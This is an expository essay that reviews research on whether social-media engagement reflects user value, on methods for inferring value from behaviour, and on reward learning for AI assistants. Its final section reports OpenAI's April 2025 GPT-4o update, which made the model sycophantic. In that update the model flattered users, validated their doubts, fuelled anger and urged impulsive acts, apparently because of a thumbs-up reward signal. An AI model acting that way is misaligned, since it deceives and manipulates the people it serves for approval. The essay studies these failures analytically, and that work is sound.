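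Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first. But when asked, users preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings usually vary). Their preference should have been clearer if the extra time showed what they wanted. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the newest-first timeline. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random one from the other timeline about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time for political tweets.

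The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all topics, its tweets were more hostile towards the other political side (0.24 SD) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD), but they also made readers slightly happier (0.12 SD).

The audit compares two timelines but doesn't check whether each person's clicks matched their answers, so some of the gap could come from an algorithm that predicts engagement badly. The chronological timeline is also a demanding standard because users had chosen the accounts in it, although Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's recommendations had influenced those choices over time.

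They then ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This third timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier. It was bound to score well on stated preference, because the same answers were used to rank the tweets and to calculate the score. A real platform would have to predict the answers for tweets that nobody had rated.

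The new timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from readers' political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side. Even after thinking about it, people may want to hear mostly from those they agree with, so asking them what they want may not remove a bias that appears in their clicks.

### Training an algorithm on quick choices

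In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) study people's bias towards their own social group, which reflection might be more likely to remove. They start from the two-system account of impulsive and deliberate behaviour, and predict that an algorithm will show more of this bias if it learns from a user's quicker choices.

In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers attached randomly chosen names to real reviews, so the same film could seem to be recommended by someone of the participant's own race and gender or by someone else. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants picked about 18% of the films recommended by people outside their group. Recommendations from their own group raised the chance of picking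 a film by 1.4 percentage points among those with plenty of time and 3.1 points among those in a hurry. An algorithm trained on the unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher, compared with 2.7 places for one trained on the hurried choices.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives the theory less support. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithms still favoured the participants' own group, by 1.9 places after training on unhurried choices and 3.3 after training on hurried ones. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. That may explain why a bias appeared in the rankings, but not why it was larger with the hurried data, since the hurried choices were no more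 biased in percentage points. *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments* (Agan, 2025) registered a larger version with about 3,200 white men, in which some hurried participants would have only one minute.

The team also audited Facebook by asking 662 American users to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each post from a friend in the first 60 items of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. For the 200 users in India, where the team compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. Yet users' ratings showed little or no preference for their own group.

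Facebook's suggestions of new friends showed no detectable bias among 436 American users. Agan and colleagues attribute this to deliberation, since people in a separate survey said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the two systems differ in other ways, and the researchers asked different questions about each. For suggested friends, they asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to add them. The audit therefore gives stronger evidence that News Feed departs from what users say they want than it does that quick behaviour is the cause.

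### Where engagement and reported value agree

The same Facebook users gave higher ratings, on average, to posts that News Feed ranked higher. The link looks weak, since a post by someone of another race had to be about a quarter of the scale higher in the user's preferences to make up for a disadvantage of roughly one place. But users rated only posts that Facebook had already put near the top. Leaving out the other posts may make the link look weaker than it is, just as height would seem to matter less in basketball if we looked only at professionals.

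Some kinds of engagement agree with users' values even on a platform whose ranking doesn't. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users of X, formerly Twitter, about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. They then measured how closely each person's order of values matched the order in her behaviour, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical):

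| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Reposts and likes matched people's values about as well as the accounts they followed did (0.30 for the whole sample of 715), but the posts the algorithm promoted did not match them (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and that the algorithm then shows them more of these posts, but they have not tested this causally. The figures for behaviour also come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up about 7% of engagement. People may also want to see posts that don't express their values. Someone who cares most about kindness, for example, may open the app for football results.

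*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports agreement, with a strong correlation between users' answers about the current short video and their behaviour. The paper treats the correlation as a sign that the questionnaire is valid. That is reasonable, but it assumes that behaviour is a sound measure of satisfaction, so the correlation can't also serve as an independent check on behaviour.

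In the largest experiment of this kind, people enjoyed articles matched to what they were drawn to more than articles chosen at random. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one model to predict which news articles people would "actually" want to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by one of the models or at random. Both models did better than random choice on every measure, including clicks, enjoyment and whether people felt better off. If the three groups were about the same size, the two models would have picked the same article for roughly two in five people.

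When the models disagreed, 52% of people accepted the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had accepted it, and answered on seven-point scales:

| | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
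| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Clicks agree with reported enjoyment here but disagree with the other three reports of value. Someone who thinks that welfare is a matter of pleasant experience could take this as support for clicks, at least for the minutes spent reading. The experiment is also weaker evidence about existing platforms than it may seem, because the "actual" model learned from what people said they wanted to read rather than from their clicks.

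### Changing the feed and measuring both

If engagement tracks value, a feed change that raises one should usually raise the other. Outside researchers can test this with browser extensions that alter what volunteers see on a site. According to *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, existing studies that use mobile apps do not change what happens inside other apps, so this evidence comes mostly from people using computers.

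In the largest such test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 American election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, for example, or added reliable news. On average, they reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. Users given the alternatives also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.04 SD), but their well-being showed no detectable change.

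On Facebook and Reddit, use and reported experience fell together. Stray and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because some of the alternatives replaced posts from accounts users followed and valued. The two alternatives with the largest falls in reported experience, 0.07 and 0.06 SD, added news or showed political posts that challenged stereotypes. In those cases, a company that relied on engagement might have been right to keep its old ranking, at least judging by users' own experience.

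The results for X are harder to interpret. People spent more time there and reported worse experiences, but the questions covered social media in general and each participant's feeds changed on all three sites at once, so the worse experiences may have happened on Facebook. The averages also don't show whether the people who spent more time on X were the ones who had worse experiences.

A platform can sometimes remove posts that people say they don't want and lose little engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) showed 1,256 users of X more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms for ten days. Milli's participants had often said that they didn't want to see such hostile posts. Changing how many of them the X users saw did not significantly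 change the users' rates of reposting and liking. This counts against the idea that a less hostile feed must be much less engaging, though it doesn't prove that engagement was exactly the same.

Changes to an app's design can also raise both viewing time and user satisfaction. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users and found that autoplay and recommendations were the main features that made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. A later field experiment, *SwitchTube*, compared a "Focus" version of YouTube's interface, for people who know what they came for, with an "Explore" version for browsing. Participants rated Focus higher for satisfaction, control and fit with their goals. They also spent somewhat longer in it, with a median of 145 minutes against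 117, so a company choosing by viewing time alone would have picked the version that users preferred.

### Whether surveys are any better

A defender of engagement can object that surveys are flawed too. People may describe the person they would like to be, and say they want investigative journalism that they will never read. They give up nothing by saying this, whereas they give up an hour of their time to watch something that long. The few who answer may also differ from other users.

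Differences in who answers a survey can severely bias its results. Suppose 6,000 of an app's 10,000 viewers are satisfied, but only 1% of them answer the survey, compared with 3% of the dissatisfied. The survey then gets 60 answers from satisfied viewers and 120 from dissatisfied ones, which gives an estimate that a third of viewers are satisfied instead of 60%. Chang and colleagues cite work that improves such estimates by modelling who responds. This helps if people who answer are similar to those who don't after adjusting for age, viewing habits and so on, but not if annoyance itself makes people answer.

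Academic studies have this problem too. In the Twitter audit, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray's extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the final survey drew 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed on the traits they measured.

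Aspirational answers distort a comparison less than a single score. If a user adds a point to every rating to be polite, the difference between two feeds stays the same. But if she adds a point only to serious items, the comparison is biased. Agan and colleagues argue that this didn't happen in their Facebook study, because participants didn't know that it was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess the study's purpose, none mentioned race. To hide a preference for their own group, participants would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group.

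That is a good answer on race, but it is less reassuring about ratings in general. Participants gave their ratings to an interviewer who was looking at their screen, and they could feel awkward about wanting to see gossip even without knowing the purpose of the study. Agan and colleagues add that a wish to look good should also have distorted the results for suggested friends, where they found no bias. But saying how familiar someone is doesn't make the participant look good or bad, so that comparison does little to rule out the problem.

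Letting the next video play takes no effort, and the lost sleep affects the viewer only the next morning. An action with a downside is better evidence of what a person values only if she has the downside in mind when she acts. A survey question can be a better test than watch time if it reminds her of the lost sleep, for instance by asking whether the last half hour was worth staying up for.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the comparison by Khambatta and colleagues, models trained on what people "actually" wanted to read picked different articles for 2,504 people than models trained on what they "ideally" wanted to read. Neither adverb is neutral, so a company that chose the question could strongly influence the answer. But it can also influence behavioural data, by choosing whether to count clicks or minutes and whether to turn autoplay on.

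### When to trust the answer over the behaviour

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a standard that could apply to both users' behaviour and their stated preferences. A person is in reflective equilibrium when she chooses as she would after her most considered judgement of all the information available at the time. Nobody can observe this state directly, but we can check whether bringing her closer to it moves her behaviour towards what she says she wants. If a user says she doesn't want angry political posts, we could slow her down, tell her how long she has been reading, or let her choose posts from a list. If she then picks fewer of them, her answer is probably the better guide to her considered preference; if she doesn't, it may have been wishful.

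A user's answers should also match what she chooses when the choice has consequences for her. A platform could give each user two weeks of a feed ranked by engagement and two weeks of one ranked by her answers, in random order and without saying which was which. She would then choose one for the next three months. By then she would know both feeds, and a careless choice could leave her with the one she liked less. If she picked the feed based on her answers and didn't switch back, her behaviour would support what she had said. Bernheim and Rangel would still regard this as one more choice situation, but at least her choice would be informed.

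The platform should also judge the two feeds by a measure that neither used for ranking. It could ask the user on random mornings whether she wishes she had watched less or more the night before. It should vary the wording and check that the answers stay much the same. It should also push for answers from people who usually ignore surveys, perhaps by paying a random sample of them.

These tests could give different results for different items, even for one person. She may be right that she doesn't want the angry posts she replies to, but wrong that she wants the documentaries she saves. If she abandons each documentary after five minutes and says the next day that she was bored, the platform should rely on her behaviour over her stated preference for documentaries. It would not yet have a reason to do the same for the angry posts.

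## Estimating value from several kinds of behaviour in a recommender

A platform can't run tests like these on every video, because few users answer surveys and most videos never get a rating. It has to estimate how much a user values an item mainly from the behaviour it already records, and some kinds of behaviour are better evidence than others. An engineer who decided that a like counts for as much as five clicks would be guessing. Researchers have tried to replace such guesses with estimates based on a trusted kind of feedback, on the timing of return visits, or on predicted survey answers.

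### Tying behaviour to an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. V affects what she does, so clicks, replies and retweets are noisy signs of it. The aim is to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that she values an item given everything she did with it. A recommender could then rank items by that probability instead of by a weighted sum of clicks and likes.

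The designer can't estimate this probability from behavioural data alone, because the data don't show which patterns of behaviour go with value. She therefore chooses an anchor, a kind of feedback whose link to value she is willing to assume. Twitter let users press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that nobody presses it for a tweet they value.

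If users press "See less often" only on notifications they don't value, those presses can help estimate how often users value the notifications they respond to in other ways. In an invented example, users click on 15,000 Twitter notifications, including 5,000 they don't value, and then press "See less often" on 300. All 300 must be among the 5,000, so users reject 6% of the unvalued notifications they click on. Now suppose users also retweeted the tweets in 1,000 of the clicked notifications and rejected only three of those notifications. If the 6% rate holds here too, users didn't value 50 of the 1,000 and valued the other 95%.

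The designer also has to specify which kinds of behaviour affect which others. In the Twitter model, clicking can change the chance that someone presses "See less often", but retweeting can't. If users seldom reject tweets they have retweeted, the model can therefore only conclude that they value them. The proof that the data determine P(V = 1 | behaviour) needs three further conditions:

- Users must press the anchor at different rates for items they value and items they don't.
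- Pressing the anchor must not affect any other behaviour, which is reasonable if it is the last thing a user does with an item.
- Once she has pressed it, the chance that she values the item must not depend on what led up to it, such as whether she clicked first.

We still need to know how many of the clicked notifications users didn't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with ones that Twitter's algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. If users click on 10% of the random notifications, they also click on 10% of the algorithm's notifications that they don't value. If they click on 15% of the algorithm's notifications overall, they must click on 20% of those they value. This gives the 5,000 clicks on unvalued notifications in the example, and a 67% chance that a user values a notification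 she clicks on.

That 67% depends entirely on the comparison, not on the anchor. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic that needs care. An algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

### What the model inferred about Twitter users

They fitted the model to three days of notifications, starting from a 50% chance that a user values any given one. The table shows the estimated chance that she values it after each kind of behaviour, in an earlier version of the model and in the final one:

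| Behaviour | Clicking does not affect rejection | Clicking can affect rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Favourited | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |
| Quoted the tweet | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier version, most behaviours, even watching the video, lowered the estimated chance of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt found that users often click on a notification to see what it is about before rejecting it. This makes rejections more common after a click, and the earlier version wrongly counted that as evidence that people dislike what they click on.

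The final version can also learn from combinations of behaviours. If a user opens a notification from her phone's home screen and then stays active in the app, the chance that she values the notification is 91%. If she was already in the app when she clicked on it, the chance is only 64%, since she might have stayed active anyway. The usual weighted sum would give her later activity the same weight in both cases.

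The order in the final column looks sensible, but the researchers had changed the model because its earlier results did not. Although their reason for the change is good, the sensible results are therefore only weak evidence for the model. A better test, which they recommend but did not report, would be to check whether the estimates predict what users say they value.

Two of the estimates seem too high because the model counts a missing rejection as a sign of value. A tweet can stay on screen for more than 20 seconds because the user has put the phone down, and that user won't press "See less often". People also reply in anger, as Milli, Belli and Hardt point out, and Epstein and colleagues later found almost no match between X users' replies and their values. Someone who has just argued with a stranger may never go back to the notification to reject it.

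The assumption about welfare is that a rejected item has no value to the user. This is false for someone who loves her sister's tweets but doesn't want her phone to buzz for each one. Users can also give feedback strategically. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found Twitter users reporting and dismissing posts to help themselves or a cause. If a group of users rejected their opponents' tweets, the model would estimate that those tweets had no value to them, and a recommender trained on its estimates might show similar tweets to fewer people.

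A positive anchor has similar problems. Users favourite tweets because they like them, but also to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Even honest rejections cover only what a user is willing to reject. If our viewer never rejects the clips that keep her up, the method gives a platform no evidence that she would be better off without them.

### Separating two reasons to come back

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits instead. It starts from the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues but lets impulse affect whether a user opens the app, as well as how long she stays. Its central assumption is that a useful session keeps bringing her back for a long time, while a moreish one does so only briefly.

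They write the rate at which she opens the app at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)],

where the sum runs over all her past visits and s is the time since each one. She would open the app at the rate μ even if past visits had no effect. A session leads directly to an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through utility. These effects fade at the rates β₁ and β₂, and β₁ is larger, so the effect of impulse fades faster. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while.

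The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what she watched. The model represents each video as a list of known features. It gives each user two unknown sets of weights, one for how moreish she finds each feature and one for how useful she finds it. The better a session's average features match a set of weights, the larger the corresponding α.

Take β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, and compare an evening of gossip videos (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with an evening of cookery videos (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4). Each leads directly to half a visit on average, but at different times:

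| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after gossip | Extra visits per day after cookery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A company that counted only return visits would judge the two evenings equally good. If it also looked at their timing, it would see that the cookery videos had a larger effect than the gossip after about 11 hours.

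Agarwal and colleagues prove that the pattern of visits is enough to recover both sets of weights. The sum of two exponential effects can be split into those effects in only one way, provided that they fade at different rates. If the user's sessions vary enough in content, the analyst can then work out how much each feature contributes to each effect. They also prove that estimates from maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, approach the true values as the data grow.

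The proof assumes that what the platform shows a user does not depend on when she visited before. A real platform could easily break this condition, for instance by saving its best videos for people who have been away for a week. The data would then mix the platform's choice of videos with the user's reasons for returning.

So far, the method has succeeded only in simulations that generated visits from the same model the researchers then fitted. It could not tell impulse and utility apart when they faded at the same rate, but its errors fell sharply as the difference between the rates grew. Ranking by estimated utility gave the simulated user as much utility as possible, while ranking by engagement gave her little more than half as much, even when moreishness and utility conflicted only slightly.

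One of these tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all for one user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar users, which would help if those users return for the same reasons.

Even with unlimited data, the proof shows only how to separate a fast effect from a slow one. The assumption about welfare is that the slow effect is utility. Habit is an obvious counterexample, since someone may keep opening the app in bed every night for years after she has stopped getting anything from it. The researchers acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, but cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together.

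The method can also undervalue content that solves a problem. If a concise video teaches a user to fix her tap, she may have no reason to come back, while a long-winded series may bring her back for a week. The model can't represent a useful session that makes her less likely to return, because neither α can be negative.

### Predicting what users would say

A platform can also ask a random sample of users about videos they have just seen, train a model to predict their answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score of every video. It can likewise predict when users will use controls such as "Not interested" and include that prediction in the score. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues summarised a workshop that included people from seven large platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual items.

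Survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed a bell curve, the model would rank two random videos correctly about 56% of the time. Wording also matters, because people rarely give less than four out of five, and "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once used a scale with four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable option.

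Controls let users give clearer instructions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. Defaults also affect how people use controls, as they do with autoplay. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

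These signals can still improve a feed. When Facebook added a prediction of which posts people would dismiss or dislike, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Short tests can be misleading, however. Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but rose above that of a comparison group within three months. Both results suggest that higher-quality content can improve retention, though retention is still a kind of engagement.

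### What Meta and YouTube say they do now

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from one to five. A small model predicts these ratings from the main system's existing forecasts of behaviour, and its output is another input to the ranking score. Videos with high predicted ratings get a modest boost, and those with low predicted ratings move down.

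Viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos Meta's older rules had identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so it is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it picks out. In a test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%, so Meta did not have to choose between better ratings and more engagement. But the question was about interest, and our viewer might truthfully say at a quarter to eleven that the videos match her interests perfectly, even if watching them then is not good for her.

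Researchers at Meta have also tried asking people whether they will come back. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They then adjusted the ranking score using p, the predicted chance of a favourable answer:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, it loses a multiple of the difference between p and 0.38.
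- Otherwise, its score stays the same.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the multiple is 0.5. A clip that scores 1.00 with p = 0.28 drops to 0.95, and one that scores 0.90 with p = 0.80 rises to 1.00 and overtakes it. The size of the bonus determines how far predicted answers can override predicted behaviour.

In a 14-day experiment, this raised visits per user by 0.03%. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues say the results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

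Without survey answers, a model correctly predicted whether users would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding users' answers about returning raised this to 83%, but adding their answers about whether a video was worth their time did not change its accuracy. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted retention would therefore reject the question about whether a video was worth users' time, which is closer to a question about welfare.

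Users who are asked whether they will return have to predict their own behaviour, and people can predict behaviour they regret. A smoker who wants to quit may know that she will probably buy cigarettes again. The result is also some evidence against using return visits as a measure of value, but it covers only one video and the following day, and Agarwal and colleagues are interested in longer-lasting effects.

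Some developers still use engagement to judge whether training on survey answers has worked. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that training a ranking system on questionnaire answers improved users' answers in a week-long test. It also treats longer watch time and more time in the app as signs of "sustained user value". *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tested an addition to that system and classified the same two measures as user satisfaction.

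YouTube says on its help pages that its recommendations aim to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". It lists signals including watch history, likes, "Not interested" responses and satisfaction surveys. It says that the homepage relies mainly on watch history, but does not say how much the surveys count.

YouTube explains in a blog post that it uses surveys to measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. The post's writer admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He might have given each video four stars and still wished he had spent the evening studying, so ratings of individual videos can miss regret about the evening as a whole.

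The table compares the assumptions that connect each method to welfare:

| Method | Assumption about welfare | How it could fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Users do not value what they reject, and a lack of rejections is a sign of value | They reject the alert rather than the tweet, reject tweets strategically, or never reject what harms them | Plausible estimates from Twitter notifications, with no reported check against surveys |
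| Return visits | Lasting effects on visits come from utility, and brief ones from impulse | Habit brings people back, or a useful video leaves them no reason to return | Simulations based on the model itself |
| Predicted answers or controls | The answer or instruction reflects what is good for the user | The question is about interest or future behaviour, people answer carelessly, or the prediction is poor | Large experiments on live platforms, with better ratings and fewer complaints over short periods |

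## Learning an AI assistant's objective from its users' behaviour

An AI assistant writes its own answers rather than picking from videos that other people made, as a recommender does, so the feedback a developer trains it on can affect every sentence it writes. The developer needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the assistant does, and can try to infer one from people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

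### From the odds of a choice to a reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one assumption can underlie both methods. People usually choose the option with the higher reward, but they sometimes err, and they err less often when the difference is large. For two options a and b, the assumption is

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β × [r(a) − r(b)],

where P is the chance of choosing an option, r is its reward, and β measures how closely choices follow rewards. If β is zero, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the better option. When someone compares two answers, the menu is those two answers. When a program only watches her behaviour, the menu is everything she could have done instead, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the analyst may get this wrong.

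Suppose our viewer goes on to another video 88% of the time when one ends. The odds of continuing are about 7.3 to 1, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of 7.3) are about 2. With β = 1, continuing seems better for her than stopping by 2 units of reward. But if autoplay adds 3 to the log-odds without making the videos any better, the same 88% implies that continuing is worse by 1 unit.

A company could test this by turning autoplay off. If she then went on 27% of the time, the log-odds would be −1, which confirms that autoplay shifts them by 3. It still wouldn't tell us which setting distorts her choice. All three accounts below predict both percentages exactly:

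| How much better going on is | Distortion with autoplay on | Distortion with autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +3 | 0 |

In the top row, having to press a button puts her off videos she would be glad to watch. In the bottom row, autoplay keeps her watching after she would rather stop. Watching her for another thousand nights would make the 88% and the 27% more precise, but it would not show which row is right. The formula allows for random errors, but autoplay's effect is not random.

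### Telling goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. We see only her actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce them.

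The viewer's late nights could therefore come from any of these pairs:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She wants the exact opposite, and always does the worst thing she can by her own standards.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces the same actions whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more situations can't resolve the ambiguity, though it can in some versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

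We can't tell whether a user wants something or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, even if the other explanations seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair made up of a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which describes how she acts on it. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Negating both parts of a sensible pair gives a person who wants the opposite and pursues the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour is unchanged, and the program is only slightly longer.

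The absurd pairs may even be simpler than the sensible one. We can describe a person who wants nothing with just a program for her actions and a reward of zero. The sensible pair would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann present this further claim as a conjecture and give only informal arguments for it. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short, but they would need to know which pair is sensible.

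An assistant that acts on the wrong pair could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if no reward function is ruled out, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, because we don't normally worry that our friends want the opposite of everything they do. They think revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail.

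The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on inferring what people want, but it does mean that a company cannot defend engagement by saying it relied only on the data. A company that reads 88% as a preference for going on is also relying on the assumption in the top row of the table.

### Adding assumptions and other feedback

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make reasonably good use of limited time, memory and attention, for example by relying on habits to save the effort of planning. This assumption makes it very unlikely that a viewer always does the opposite of what she wants, since working out the worst option takes as much effort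 as working out the best. It also gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, so a plan the viewer considered over breakfast would count for more than her failure to press a button during a five-second countdown.

Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, in which apparent biases are good solutions to problems our ancestors faced. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that people's goals differ from what evolution selected for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version avoids the second objection if it assumes only that people pursue their own goals under limits. But it still favours the viewer's reflective plan over her later choice, and which of the two should count is disputed.

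Using different types of feedback can also narrow down the possible reward functions. Jeon and colleagues treat giving an instruction, making a correction and switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, even if nobody lists the options. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen stopping it over letting it carry on. An analyst can combine such evidence by multiplying together the probabilities of all the person's choices under each reward function.

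Suppose we consider the top and bottom rows of the autoplay table equally likely. One morning we ask the viewer to choose between a short evening of videos and a long one, and she chooses the short one. If nothing distorts her morning choices, the probability of that answer is 12% under the top row, where going on is better by 2, and 73% under the bottom row, where it is worse by 1. Her answer therefore raises the probability of the bottom row from 50% to 86%.

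But someone who favours the top row could reply that her morning choices have a bias of 3 towards stopping, perhaps because she can't imagine how good the videos will be. Then the top row also gives a 73% chance that she picks the short evening, so her answer doesn't help us choose between the rows. The formula also treats her answers as independent given the reward, so if she makes the same mistake every morning, asking her ten times would make us more confident without making us more accurate.

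Using several types of feedback helps most when we have reason to believe that they go wrong in different ways. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot's model of a person is wrong, learning from that person can leave the robot with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

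One change, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI as also saying in that assessment that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

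For example, suppose a frank answer scores 5 on the primary signal and 2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 4 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs-up. If predicted thumbs-up gets 10% of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the frank answer wins by 4.7 to 4.1. If predicted thumbs-up gets 30%, the flattering answer wins by 4.3 to 4.1, even though neither signal has become less accurate and the primary one still has most of the weight.

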